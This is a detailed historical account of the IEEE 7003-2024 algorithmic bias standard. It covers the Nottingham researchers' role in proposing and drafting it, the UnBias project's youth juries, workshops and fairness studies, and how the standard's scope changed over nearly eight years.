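# Horizon Nottingham researchers and the IEEE P7003 standard on algorithmic bias

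## Horizon, Ansgar Koene and the proposal for a bias standard

IEEE 7003-2024, the *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, is a voluntary technical standard on how organisations should consider bias when they build and run algorithmic systems. Its publisher, IEEE, is the world's largest professional association for engineers and technologists. IEEE approved the standard on 11 December 2024, published it on 24 January 2025 and offers the text free of charge (IEEE, 2025). The project was numbered P7003 while the standard was in draft.

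Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats some people or groups compared with others. Software now helps to decide who sees a job advertisement or gets a loan, so such differences can matter a good deal to the people they disadvantage.

P7003 began with a proposal by two researchers, Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and Paula Boddington of Oxford. Koene worked at Horizon Digital Economy Research, a Nottingham institute, and became the first chair of the working group, the volunteers who drafted the standard. Liz Dowthwaite, a colleague at Horizon, became the group's secretary.

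### Horizon and the UnBias project

When the proposal was submitted, Koene was co-leading UnBias, a research project on algorithmic bias. It ran from September 2016 to December 2018 and brought together Horizon, the Human Centred Computing Group at Oxford and the Centre for Intelligent Systems and their Applications at Edinburgh. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funded it through grant EP/N02785X/1, under a call for research on trust, identity, privacy and security. The researchers wanted to know how people experience internet services that run on algorithms, and how designers make those algorithms. Much of the work consisted of group studies with members of the public. The team also wrote policy recommendations and worked with young people to produce a "fairness toolkit".

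The standard was part of UnBias's work from early on. On its web page *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations (P7003)*, the project classed its work with IEEE as stakeholder engagement, a step towards its own recommendations on design and regulation. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018) state in the acknowledgements of *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* that both Nottingham officers participated as part of UnBias, under the EPSRC grant. This establishes who supported their time in the early years, but it is not evidence that any particular finding reached the text of the standard, which IEEE approved six years after UnBias closed.

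### The Global Initiative and the formal sponsor

P7003 is part of the P7000 series, a set of IEEE standards projects on the ethics of technology. The series came out of what is now the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which the IEEE Standards Association launched in April 2016. The Initiative's other main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long discussion document on how to build such systems around human well-being. The P7000 projects were meant to turn that document's principles into guidance that a company could follow.

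The Initiative and the P7000 series both grew fast. By May 2018, according to slides that Koene presented for IEEE (2018) at a workshop on software fairness, more than 850 people were taking part in the Initiative, and the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* covered more than 120 issues with candidate recommendations. Koene had sent in suggestions when IEEE asked for public comments on the document in December 2016. The P7000 series had eleven projects at the start of 2018 and thirteen by that May. P7000 dealt with ethical concerns during system design, P7002 with data privacy, P7004 with the data of children and students, and P7009 with fail-safe design.

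The Initiative, an ethics programme, inspired P7003 and supplied many of the people involved, but it was not the formal sponsor. Every IEEE standards project needs a sponsor, a standing committee that answers for the project's authorisation. For P7003 this was the Software and Systems Engineering Standards Committee (S2ESC) of the IEEE Computer Society. The society's *Software & Systems Engineering Standards Committee* page describes S2ESC as chartered by the society's Standards Activities Board to codify professional norms in software. When the standard came out, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* described the project in terms of the Initiative and did not mention S2ESC.

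### The proposal of 2017

Koene (2017) explained the proposal to engineers in *Algorithmic bias*, a two-page article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. He and Boddington had made the proposal within the Global Initiative, with the support of its executive director, John C. Havens. They were responding to growing worry among legislators, campaigners, academics and industry bodies about unwanted bias in systems whose workings users cannot inspect.

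Koene gave four examples:

- COMPAS, a program that courts in parts of the United States used for advice on sentencing, showed apparent racial bias.
- Software for checking passport photographs wrongly registered the eyes of Asian people as closed.
- Algorithms that judged a beauty pageant disproportionately favoured white features.
- Google's advertising algorithm appeared to show better-paid jobs to men more often than to women.

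Koene's sources for these were news reports and a blog post, and he hedged two of the four with "apparent" and "appeared". None came from Horizon's own research, which had started only a few months earlier. He did mention UnBias in the article, citing its public funding and the Partnership on AI, an industry initiative, to show that others saw the need for ethical design standards.

The case for a standard, rather than a law or a lawsuit, depends on Koene's claim that developers very rarely make an algorithm biased on purpose. Drawing on a White House report, he attributed bias to poorly selected or outdated data, historical prejudice in the records, and systems that mistake correlation for causation. Developers can catch such accidental errors by following a good procedure. A procedure does little for a developer who discriminates deliberately, and the proposal was not aimed at that case.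 Koene also pointed to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, then a year from taking effect, which has a non-binding recital on a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. How courts would interpret it was still unclear.

The proposal needed a scope distinct from that of P7001, the transparency project that Alan Winfield led. P7001 was meant to let users or regulators see how a system works, while P7003 dealt with how a system's outcomes affect people and whether differences in those outcomes are justified. A lender might publish all its scoring code and still turn down one group of applicants without good reason, and an outsider might detect that pattern in the lender's decisions without seeing the code.

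Koene expected certification to follow. A company that met the standard could tell customers and regulators that it had used up-to-date best practice in design and testing. The working group later removed certification from the project's stated purpose.

### Why the aim was never to remove all bias

Koene and colleagues gave search engines and recommendation systems as typical cases for P7003 because any system that produces different results for different people can be accused of bias. A search engine, for example, must rank some pages above others to be useful, and the owners of the lower pages lose visitors as a result. The proposal therefore needed a way to tell acceptable differences from unacceptable ones.

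Its answer was operational justification, which a difference in treatment has when the system's task supplies a reason for it. In web search, relevance to the query is such a reason. If a ranking also depended on who owned a page, and ownership had no bearing on relevance, that part of the difference would be unjustified. The project's original statement of limitations, which UnBias published, accepted justified bias as a fundamental part of classifying information and making decisions. In *The Bias Against Bias*, an undated IEEE Standards Association article from the drafting years, Koene said that a difference in the output is probably unwanted if it does not trace back to a difference in the input that matters for the task.

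Chris Clifton of Purdue University, the group's second vice-chair, used store credit cards to make the same point. A retailer wants its algorithm to be biased against people who cannot repay, and few would object to that, but a bias against men or against women would be objectionable. Clifton added that a system with no bias would decide at random, like a coin toss. That is slightly too strong, since a shop could also approve everyone, but in either case the system would no longer screen applicants for their ability to repay.

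Koene and colleagues defined unjustified bias as differential treatment on criteria "for which no operational justification is given". This test leaves a gap, because a business can often give such a justification. An insurer, for example, may find that a legally protected characteristic predicts claims. The 2018 paper partly closed the gap with a separate category, inappropriate bias, for differences that are legally or morally unacceptable in the society where the system operates, even if they are useful to the operator. The original scope had a similar safeguard. It counted as "negative bias" any use of information that conflicts with anti-discrimination law, and it also covered groups that the law does not name.

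In his 2018 slides, Koene reduced this to four questions for a developer: who will be affected, what the criteria for the decision are, how the developer justifies those criteria, and whether the justifications are acceptable where the system will run. The last question is the hardest because answering it requires a software team to make a social and legal judgement.

Koene and colleagues described how an online retailer might apply the process to a new recommendation system. Early on, the retailer lists its likely customers and identifies groups that need special consideration, such as people with visual impairments. When it assembles test data, it checks that the data includes enough people from these groups. Throughout, it records each criterion behind the recommendations and the reason for using it, so that it can respond if a customer or regulator later complains. The retailer also learns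 which uses of the system it has not tested, for instance with customers of other ages.

### How IEEE makes a standard

An IEEE project starts with a Project Authorization Request (PAR), the document that fixes its scope and purpose. A study group may first spend up to six months finding out whether enough people are interested. Once IEEE approves the PAR, a working group drafts the text. According to the IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2018) for 7 May, IEEE staff told the P7003 volunteers that a project has at most four years from approval of the PAR to approval of the standard, and can be extended by one or two years on request. Members may not show drafts to outsiders.

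Once the working group has approved its draft, the Standards Association invites members who have registered an interest in the subject to vote on it. The ballot also involves public review and the resolution of comments. According to Koene and colleagues, a draft that wins at least 75% approval goes to a review committee of the Standards Board, which checks it against IEEE's bylaws and operations manual. The board then votes, and a simple majority is enough to approve the standard. An approved standard is valid for ten years.

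This procedure limits what any one institution can do. People join a working group as individuals, whatever their employer, and the rules treat them as equals. By early 2018, P7003 had 78 participants, split roughly evenly between universities, industry and civil society. Horizon's researchers could propose text and run meetings, but they needed the agreement of the group, and then of balloters who had not taken part in the drafting.

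The standard took far longer than the two and a half to three years that Koene and colleagues expected between proposal and publication. The AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, an entry in a British catalogue of AI standards, dates the start of the draft stage to 17 February 2017, nearly eight years before approval. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Notes* (2021) record that IEEE extended the authorisation by two years, to 31 December 2023. The PAR that IEEE now lists for the standard dates from 21 September 2023, after the group had amended the scope and purpose.

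### Who held office

The sponsor of a working group appoints its chair. Koene already held the post at the first meeting, a teleconference on 5 May 2017, where he presented an outline of the standard that he had prepared with Boddington's help. According to the IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2017) for that day, members would elect the vice-chair and the secretary. Koene, Boddington and Havens were among the 18 voting members present.

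Koene's Working Group heard on 20 June 2017 that Boddington had been elected vice-chair, and its *Meeting Minutes* (2017) for that date show the post of secretary still vacant. The *Meeting Minutes* (2018) for 12 January record that she had had to step down and that members were to send Dowthwaite nominations for a successor. The minutes for 10 April record Clifton's appointment. One of the two proposers had therefore left office just as the group was turning from exploratory discussion to writing. Early in 2019, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias* (2019) listed Koene, Clifton and Dowthwaite as the three officers.

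Koene chaired the group earlier, but IEEE lists Gerlinde Weger as chair of the group that finished the standard. Weger is a consultant on AI ethics and organisational change. She has more than 28 years' experience in advanced technology, according to The Fast Mode, an online technology publication. She had attended meetings since 2018, when she was working on whether data represent the people a system affects.

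No exact date has been found for the handover from Koene to Weger. The Working Group's *P7003 Draft Minutes* (2022) for 6 October list Koene as a voting member affiliated with both the University of Nottingham and EY, the accounting and consulting firm, and its *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 3 November record no change of chair. Neither attendance list identifies a chair, however, so the minutes don't establish who held the post that autumn. The IEEE Standards Association article calls Koene the former chair and Weger the chair, so Weger must have taken over before it appeared. The article mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and refers to the standard as a draft, so its text dates from between then and December 2024.

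When Horizon Digital Economy Research announced the published standard, it credited Koene as chair and Dowthwaite as secretary and did not mention Weger. Koene stayed involved after leaving Horizon. He organised and moderated a session for the Internet Governance Forum's *Context Dependent AI Governance* (2025). The programme gave his affiliation as EY and listed Weger among the speakers on the finished standard.

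## What Horizon's UnBias studies did and found

While Koene and Dowthwaite were setting up the P7003 working group, they were helping to run UnBias's studies of how people experience and judge algorithms. The team held discussion groups with teenagers, workshops with professionals, and an exercise in which people chose between algorithms. These studies collected opinions and the reasons behind them but did not test any deployed system for bias.

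### The youth juries

A youth jury is a discussion group in which young people debate a problem and then recommend what to do about it. UnBias ran 27 juries with more than 250 participants, mostly aged 13 to 17, according to *Youth Juries* (2018), its report for those who took part. The first 14 juries, in February and March 2017, mostly discussed scenarios. The other 13, between November 2017 and April 2018, relied more on activities.

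*They don't really listen to people*, by Creswick, Dowthwaite and colleagues, analysed the first wave of juries, which had 144 participants with an average age of 15. Each jury lasted two hours. A facilitator explained what algorithms do and gave examples on three themes: personalisation, attempts to manipulate search results, and transparency and regulation. The jurors then described their own experiences and said what they would change. One researcher coded all the transcripts for recurring themes, and three colleagues independently coded a random selection as a check.

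Many jurors liked personalisation because it saved them time, and many resisted it by installing ad blockers, switching browsers or giving false names. These tactics didn't always work, and jurors often expressed a sense of powerlessness in the discussions. Terms and conditions annoyed them most. Jurors found the terms unreadable but had to accept them to use a site their friends were on, and some suspected that companies made them confusing on purpose. The jurors asked for simple language, bullet points, a plain statement of who buys their data, and tick boxes for accepting some terms and refusing others. One suggested that a platform should email users after selling their data, so that they could object.

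The juries also discussed whether companies should publish their code. UnBias reported that most participants thought this would not help, because few people could read the code, and that some worried hackers would exploit it. One participant proposed offering explanations in several formats, such as a video or a short list. In the key findings it presented that October, UnBias (2018) added that some jurors found personalisation useful for music and entertainment but worrying in news feeds.

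In the questionnaires, 84.3% of jurors wanted more control over their personal data and 65.6% wanted more influence over how digital services are run. Only 44.8% thought that anyone would listen to young people about the internet they want. These figures describe people who attended sessions designed to make them think about these problems, not British teenagers in general.

Little of this concerns the kind of bias that matters for P7003. The facilitators showed the jurors examples of biased results, but Creswick and colleagues wrote mainly about consent, personal data and control. The juries could not show whether any system treated one group worse than another.

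A companion paper by Perez, Koene and colleagues, *Young people's policy recommendations on algorithm fairness*, described the juries while they were still in progress and concentrated on a right to know how algorithms shape the web. A second, *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries* by Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2019), tested the jury method with data from an earlier set of juries on children's digital rights. In that set, 107 participants watched live actors perform the scenarios, and another 109 watched the same actors on video. The researchers found no major differences between the two groups' survey answers, so schools could use the cheaper videos. Because everyone in the study attended a jury, the comparison can't show how much the discussion itself changed anyone's mind.

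### The stakeholder workshops

UnBias also asked professionals what makes an algorithm fair. Koene, Webb and Patel (2017), in *1st UnBias Stakeholder workshop*, reported on a meeting in London on 3 February 2017, three months before the P7003 working group first met. They counted 15 participants and four facilitators, whereas UnBias (2017) counted 25 stakeholders in a blog post. The higher number fits better with the rest of the workshop report, which gives 24 organisations and four discussion groups of five to seven people. Eleven of the organisations were academic. The businesses were three small or medium-sized companies and a consultancy, so none of the large platforms under discussion attended.

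Before the meeting, participants rated a working definition of fairness that the team had written. It treated fairness as a judgement, dependent on context, of an algorithm's process or outcomes against social and cultural values. The team listed several possible tests:

- the gap between the best and worst outcomes;
- the sum of all outcomes;
- the worst case;
- equal treatment of everyone, regardless of "task-irrelevant factors".

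Most participants called the definition good or a reasonable starting point. One rated it "way off", arguing that an algorithm is only a tool and that fairness should be judged mainly by the behaviour, aims and methods of the people using it.

The last of the four tests is close to P7003's idea of operational justification. The team, not the participants, wrote the definition and sent it out for comment, so the resemblance shows that Koene was working with similar ideas in both projects. The test is not a research result that the standard could have adopted.

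The participants' own suggestions for designers were more specific. They wanted developers to measure how outcomes differ between groups, trace which data and thresholds change a decision, and give people a way to appeal. They also wanted sensitive information kept in the data for training and testing. A developer who deletes every record of sex, for example, can no longer check whether the system treats men and women differently.

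In the discussions of case studies, participants pointed out that censorship rules cover the removal of content but not its ranking, although a very low ranking can hide a page almost as well. They also distinguished between two approaches to transparency, publishing source code and helping people understand a process. Openness also makes a system easier to manipulate, and they suggested that independent auditors and certification could reduce that risk. The conference poster *A multi-stakeholder perspective on the regulation and design of algorithm fairness* (Koene, Portillo and colleagues, 2017) recorded the view that personalisation is acceptable for shopping but not for news, much as some of the teenagers had said. According to the blog post, someone also asked whether people who try to make data fairer might build in their own biases.

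The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not identify who said it. This makes it easier to speak openly but hides which sector held which view. UnBias did note a general split between people from industry, who often regarded algorithms as commercially sensitive, and campaigning organisations, which asked for more openness. In *Work-in-progress*, Webb, Koene and colleagues (2018) presented this kind of dialogue as a way to identify opportunities for governing online services. Such dialogue is well suited to collecting options and objections, but it cannot show whether auditing, certification or anything else on the list would reduce bias.

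The second workshop, held at the Wellcome Collection in London on 19 June 2017, moved from problems to solutions. In the first half, participants were to choose the fairest of four algorithms for sharing out a limited resource, initially from the results alone and then with the reasoning behind each algorithm. The second half was for ideas about an "empathy" tool that would help designers find possible sources of bias in their systems.

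### Choosing between five algorithms

*It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm* (Webb, Patel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a version of this exercise with five algorithms. The 39 participants were in four groups: nine computer science undergraduates, seven postgraduate or postdoctoral computer scientists, ten people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and 13 working professionals from the project's stakeholder panel.

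The task was to assign 34 coursework topics to 34 students, one each. The students had rated every topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and the ratings came from a real course. A student's "utility" was the rating that he or she had given to the topic received. "Distance" measured inequality, by adding up the gaps between each student's utility and everyone else's. Each algorithm pursued a different aim:

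| Algorithm | What it does | Total utility | Average per student | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Minimises distance, keeping at least 70% of the maximum total utility | 168 | 4.9 | 252 |
| A2 | Makes the worst-off student as happy as possible, keeping at least 70% of the maximum total utility | 185 | 5.4 | 1,454 |
| A3 | Maximises total utility | 213 | 6.3 | 994 |
| A4 | Makes the worst-off student as happy as possible | 178 | 5.2 | 1,452 |
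| A5 | Minimises distance | 136 | 4.0 | 132 |

A5, which aimed only for equality, gave the most even result, but the average student was indifferent to the topic they received. A1 allowed a little more inequality and raised the average by almost a full point.

Participants first saw only the results, as graphs and totals. They chose the algorithms they liked most and least, wrote down their reasons and discussed them for 10 to 20 minutes. They then received a one-line explanation of each algorithm, chose again and held another discussion. They could name more than one algorithm each time.

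A3 was the most popular choice in both rounds, with 27 selections in the first and 24 in the second, but almost half of the preferences went to other algorithms. The particular data may have helped A3, which beat A2 and A4 on both total utility and equality. Those two measures gave no reason to prefer A2 or A4, whose only possible advantage was in how they treated the worst-off student.

About 30% of the first-round choices changed in the second round, and eight participants switched to favouring the algorithm they had liked least. Support grew for algorithms that balanced two aims. Webb and colleagues pointed out that the explanations, the discussion between the rounds, or simply more time to think could have caused the changes. Comparison groups that went through the same steps without the explanations would have helped to separate these causes. The quantitative results were not statistically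 significant.

Nearly all the participants talked about fairness, but they disagreed about what was fair. Some wanted everyone to be at least slightly happy, while others accepted more variation as long as nobody was very unhappy. Some rejected equal results as the goal, arguing that treating people fairly can mean taking their circumstances into account. One objected that a student might not deserve a better topic. They also disagreed about whether a professor who knew the students would allocate topics more fairly than a computer or would just show favouritism.

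Participants' choices depended heavily on what was at stake. One was content with A3 because getting a disliked project is "not that big of a deal", while another wanted to know whether a rating of 1 meant mild dislike or certain failure. When the researchers asked what else would help them decide, participants often wanted to know more about the situation rather than the algorithms. Some without a technical background found the technical descriptions almost meaningless until the researchers explained the terms.

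Webb and colleagues thought that people might at least agree on which algorithms are definitely unfair, but the evidence for this is thin because choices of the least-preferred algorithm also varied widely. They had better evidence for concluding that no single algorithm is likely to seem fair in every setting, and that regulators should therefore set requirements for each area of use. This counts against writing one measure of fairness into a standard meant for every industry. The team later repeated the study, slightly changed, with a larger and broader sample, and early results suggested that preferences varied with nationality.

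The exercise had a small, highly educated sample. It also left out discrimination in P7003's sense, because participants knew only the students' ratings, not their sex, race or disability. The results concern how people think a benefit should be shared, not how they would judge a system that disadvantaged a particular group.

### The toolkit and the policy work

UnBias turned its discussions into teaching materials called the Fairness Toolkit. Young people and professionals helped create its three main parts. Awareness Cards help young people invent scenarios in which a biased system affects them. They use TrustScape posters to describe their worries about the online world and what they would like to see instead. People in industry, government or research use MetaMap posters to reply to a TrustScape. The toolkit can start a conversation between users and designers, but it contains no procedure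 for checking a system for bias.

UnBias also listed contributions to seven British inquiries, on subjects including fake news, children's use of the internet and algorithms in decision-making. It used the youth juries as evidence for a 2018 parliamentary inquiry into social media and young people's health. UnBias stated that Koene drew on both the project's investigations and its work on P7003 for his written evidence to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, which reported in April 2018.

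The clearest claim of influence on policy concerns the protection of children. *Protecting the rights of young people within the digital space*, a University of Nottingham case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, credits Horizon's findings with helping to bring about an amendment to the Data Protection Act 2018. The amendment required the data protection regulator to write the Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of standards for online services that children are likely to use. Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign for the amendment, called UnBias and an earlier Horizon project instrumental. She knew the work well but was not a detached judge of it, because her foundation had collaborated with Horizon since 2014 and Koene was one of the foundation's trustees.

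Koene also led a study for the European Parliament, published in 2019, that reviewed legal, technical and organisational options for governing algorithmic accountability and transparency. His co-authors included other members of UnBias and Chris Clifton, the vice-chair of the P7003 group. In October 2018, while finishing the study, the team planned to recommend that public bodies publish an assessment of each algorithmic system's likely effects, including bias, and let the public challenge it. They also wanted a new regulator to classify systems by the harm they could do.

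Standards had a small part in this plan. If a system could cause moderately severe and irreversible harm, its provider would be liable even without being at fault, but certification against a suitable standard might reduce that liability. This would have given companies a financial reason to adopt a standard like P7003, whose stated purpose at the time included certification. But the authors' October summary did not name P7003 and described the standards as still to be determined.

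### What the team said it carried into P7003

In its key findings, UnBias listed P7003 as a project output under contributions to standards, and described its contribution as chairing the standard's development. The findings do not link any result of the juries, workshops or algorithm-choice exercise to the draft. On its P7003 web page, UnBias filed the standard under stakeholder engagement. The page's list of related publications, which runs to June 2019, includes papers on the standard, regulation and machine learning, but none of the youth jury papers.

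Later statements are no more specific. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *UnBias* (2019), an update on the project, lists the jury papers and Koene's talks on standards separately. It also reports that Koene moved to EY, which offered him a post as an adviser on AI regulation because of his UnBias work. Horizon's 2025 announcement of the published standard does not mention any research findings.

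The university's case study does not mention IEEE or P7003. The omission means little, since the case study was about children's rights and the standard was still years from publication. But no known final report, funder record or other statement by the team attributes anything in P7003 to a particular UnBias finding, method or recommendation.

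## How the draft changed between 2017 and 2025

The P7003 working group revised the contents and aim of its standard over nearly eight years of drafting. The group's minutes record reasons for many of the changes up to late 2022. No minutes are known from 2023 or 2024, when the group finished the text.

### The plan of 2018

In 2018, Koene and colleagues reported an informal survey of the group's 78 participants. Eighteen named computer science as a field of expertise and eight named engineering. Law, business and policy had six each, the humanities four, the social sciences three, the arts two and the natural sciences one. Computer science and engineering made up about half of the answers, but the counts are only a rough guide to the group's expertise because many people did not answer and some named several fields.

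Of the 39 participants who gave a location, 11 were in the United States, 6 in the United Kingdom, 3 each in Canada and Germany, and only 1 in Africa. Koene and colleagues acknowledged a strong tilt towards North America and Western Europe. In April 2019 Maroussia Lévesque, an independent member, told the Working Group that people without industry support needed funding to take part. IEEE did not pay for participation, so Koene started a list of possible funders. The IEEE Standards Association later stated that the group had achieved a balance of geography, gender and sector. The attendance lists give employers but not countries, so they cannot confirm the geographic balance.

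The group spent its first eight months recruiting members and discussing what the standard might cover. It then settled on three kinds of material:

- Four "foundational" sections would explain the types of bias and the law, psychology and culture behind them.
- Eight design sections would guide developers through tasks such as identifying affected groups, checking data and evaluating results.
- An annex of use cases would describe systems that had produced unintended bias or raised particular concerns about it.

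Koene and colleagues acknowledged that foundational sections might look unusual in an industry standard, but they wanted designers to understand the ethical problem rather than just follow a checklist. The design sections would include questions to help teams find bias they might otherwise miss. They would also list classes of solution with links to current research, because the best solution depends on the context and the research was developing quickly.

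A member with experience of how companies deal with standards proposed the use cases to persuade businesses that an ethics standard was worth adopting. One was Tay, a chatbot that outsiders deliberately corrupted with biased input. Another was software that reads facial expressions to help decide which patients to see first, which could do serious damage if its accuracy differed between groups.

### Who did the work

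The IEEE P7003 Working Group reviewed progress on every section on 8 November 2018. Pascal Jurgens of the University of Mainz reported on the types of bias, Lévesque on law, Arthur Gwagwa of Strathmore University on culture, and Adam Smith of the Piccadilly Group on evaluating outcomes. Clifton reported on design stages, and Allison Gardner of Keele University was collecting use cases. None of them worked at Nottingham. There was no progress to report on five of the design sections, and the group was not sure who was writing about psychology.

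Koene mainly coordinated the drafting. He redrafted the scope, drew diagrams of how the sections fitted together and set up the master document. Dowthwaite served as secretary. These tasks gave the Nottingham officers more say over the structure of the draft than over the wording of most sections.

Eleven attendance lists show how participation changed. The figures exclude IEEE staff and include Koene under Nottingham, even after he added EY as an affiliation. A quorum was the minimum number of voting members the group needed to make decisions.

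| Meeting | People present | Nottingham | Oxford and Edinburgh | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 17 | 1 | 3 | Not stated |
| November 2018 | 24 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| February–March 2019 | 34 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| April 2019 | 22 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| October 2019 | 21 | 1 | 0 | No |
| July 2021 | 18 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| September 2021 | 13 | 1 | 0 | No |
| June 2022 | 9 | 2 | 0 | No |
| September 2022 | 15 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
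| October 2022 | 13 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| November 2022 | 14 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

No one from Oxford or Edinburgh, Nottingham's partners in UnBias, appears on any of these lists after the meeting of February and March 2019. The later lists also include few people from large technology companies. One person from Amazon Web Services attended in September 2021 and one from Alibaba in October 2022, neither as a voting member. Six of the 14 people at the November 2022 meeting were independents.

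The group also missed its quorum in May and June 2021. On 9 June 2022 only nine people joined the call, eight of them voting members. Meetings rotated between time zones, and the late ones had the lowest attendance. In September 2022, after several late meetings had failed to reach a quorum, the Working Group moved the late slot an hour earlier. The number of voting members had evidently fallen by then, since nine made a quorum in October 2022, whereas 13 had not been enough three years earlier.

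### The restructuring of 2019

The busiest meeting on these lists took place on 28 February and 1 March 2019, partly in person and partly online. Takashi Egawa of NEC, a Japanese electronics company, had worked on some standards that nobody used, and he spoke about how to write one that people will use. The group still wanted a text that made companies think, but it agreed that companies also had to be able to check that they had met each requirement.

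The Working Group then examined the outline section by section. It found that "person categorization" overlapped with the sections on data and on evaluating the system's processing. Members thought developers had a greater need for guidance on who a system would affect and what those people needed. They therefore proposed renaming the section "Stakeholder Analysis". They also proposed moving it much earlier in a project, just before risk assessment, which makes sense because a team needs to consider who might be affected before it can assess the risk to them.

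Members also proposed dropping the section on resilience against manipulation. They considered hacking and other cybersecurity problems outside their scope and expertise, and thought that other sections, such as the one on data, could cover the rest. In April, Gardner asked the group to make sure that useful points, such as keeping a human involved, were included elsewhere. Dropping the section was still a loss, because outside manipulation was what had gone wrong with Tay.

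The group planned to split the section on documentation and transparency because it combined two separate questions. One part would explain how a company should record its compliance, and the other would cover who may see those records: the public, regulators, auditors or an internal ethics board. The group expected disclosure to depend on how much risk a system posed, and saw balancing trade secrets against public scrutiny as a key difficulty.

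It also withdrew the use cases from the draft because members did not think a published standard should present specific organisations as examples of bad behaviour. They thought naming and shaming could be legitimate, but that the people who would benefit from it do not read standards. The real cases became an internal reference, and a team was to write fictional ones.

In April 2019 the Working Group divided the draft into normative clauses and informative annexes. A company must meet the requirements in normative text to claim conformance, whereas informative text only explains. All four foundational sections became annexes. The first clause was to turn their content into actions, since otherwise a company could conform without applying any of it.

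This left much of the draft to rewrite. Six months later, after about ten members had met other P7000 groups in Berlin, the Working Group noted that much of its text was still informative. It also heard that P7010, the project on measures of well-being, had settled for a "recommended practice", in which "should" replaces "shall". The P7010 group had been recommending things that nobody had yet done. The P7003 Working Group kept to a full standard, reasoning that companies would adopt it voluntarily in any case.

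That choice limited what the standard could contain. Randy Rannow of Silverdraft Supercomputing pointed out that normative clauses should be verifiable, and Smith pointed out that they could not refer to legal frameworks. The standard also could not specify which laws or ethical principles companies in many countries should obey, but it could call for them to identify the ones that applied and record what they were following.

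### From "negative" to "unwanted" bias

The original scope, as reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, covered addressing and eliminating "negative bias", which it defined partly by its source, such as overly subjective data. In 2018, Koene and colleagues replaced the term with "unintended, unjustified and inappropriate" bias.

At the 2019 meeting, members objected that the original scope often implied that bad input data was the whole problem, although bias can enter at any stage of design or use. They considered wording that focused on direct negative effects people experience because of their group membership. Developers would have to report and investigate such effects, but the effects would not automatically count as wrong. Some members also suggested human rights as a reference point, since anti-discrimination laws differ so much between countries. By November 2022, the Working Group had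 decided not to define bias in the Project Authorization Request (PAR), because a definition might narrow the standard's use.

The stated purpose changed too. According to StandICT.eu's *IEEE*, a catalogue entry for the project, it was originally to avoid "unjustified differential impact on users". The published version has "unwanted differential impact on stakeholders". "Stakeholders" is broader, since a person whose loan application a system rejects may never have used it. "Unwanted" is harder to interpret than "unjustified" because it doesn't specify who does not want the difference.

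The project accepted justified bias from the beginning, but its emphasis shifted towards the intentional use of bias. The published purpose includes helping developers to "define, measure and communicate how bias is used", and when the Working Group announced the standard, it gave the goal as optimising "productive bias" as well as reducing harmful bias. The IEEE Standards Association's article exaggerates this change by saying that the group quickly realised its goal was to help organisations use bias intentionally, not to eliminate it.

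### Certification and specific methods

In the original plan, the scope included methods to help users "certify" their work on bias, and the purpose referred to "certification under this standard". In June 2017 the Working Group noted that certification might require registration authorities, considered deleting the word and put off the decision. In the 2018 paper, users would "assert" what they had done, but at the meeting in early 2019 members were still discussing how optional sections would affect certification.

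Meanwhile, IEEE was developing certification separately through its ECPAIS programme. By December 2021 the City of Vienna had received the first certification under CertifAIEd, a framework based on ECPAIS, according to the IEEE P7003 Working Group's *P7003 Draft Agenda* (2021). In June 2022 the Working Group considered saying that P7003 would help towards that certificate but not guarantee it. In November it approved changes to the PAR that removed certification, reasoning that certification is not a goal of standards.

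The published scope no longer mentions certification, and the purpose no longer includes the sentence on certification under the standard. But the purpose still refers to "certification-oriented processes and methodologies". There is no explanation in the available minutes for why that phrase remained. It may be an oversight, or the group may have changed its mind in 2023.

The Working Group moved away more gradually from the plan to prescribe specific methods. In 2018 the intended contents included benchmarking procedures and criteria for choosing validation data, the data a developer uses to check a finished system. By September 2022 the Working Group said it had been avoiding specific methodologies, even though the PAR still called for them. By then the sections covered a system's whole life, not only its creation.

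At the 2019 meeting, Working Group members observed that a team applying the standard only once, during design or just before launch, might miss bias that emerges with repeated use. In July 2021 the group wanted to extend its life-cycle document to cover the retirement of a system. By June 2022 members were also working on the "bias profile", a record of decisions and findings about bias that a company keeps as the system changes.

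The published scope, which IEEE gives in full, covers "processes and methodologies" and criteria for selecting data sets, but does not mention benchmarking. Like the purpose, it retains some of the older thinking. It still describes bias as an issue "in the creation of algorithms and models", which is narrower than the life-cycle process the group had adopted.

### What happened to the foundational sections

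By November 2018 Jurgens's team, which was working on the taxonomy of bias, had a chart of the types of bias and the stages at which they arise. Other members later began a different kind of taxonomy, a structured glossary of the terms used throughout the standard. In July 2021 the Working Group recorded "tension and misunderstanding" between the two approaches. Members suggested keeping both, with the original work as an informative section under another name. The September meeting had no quorum, so the Working Group turned to a written vote on whether to separate the two.

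By June 2022 the section was called "Conceptualizing Algorithmic Bias", and members were asking whether anyone was working on it. That October the Working Group planned a table of types of bias but doubted it could ever be complete. One suggestion was to point readers to outside lists instead.

The legal section was one of the first that the group drafted, and members called it "basically complete" in June 2022. Five months later they found that the material on some regulations needed updating and that a passage on Indian data protection had to be removed. A survey of national laws would have kept going out of date after publication.

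The psychology section never had enough authors. The group merged the psychology and culture teams in 2019 because their subjects overlapped, and later renamed the psychology section "Human Factors". The section needed more people in July 2021, and in November 2022 it still needed someone to take it over and rewrite it. The culture section had active contributors throughout, including Gwagwa at the start and Clare James, an independent member, near the end. James was looking for help to add material on disability.

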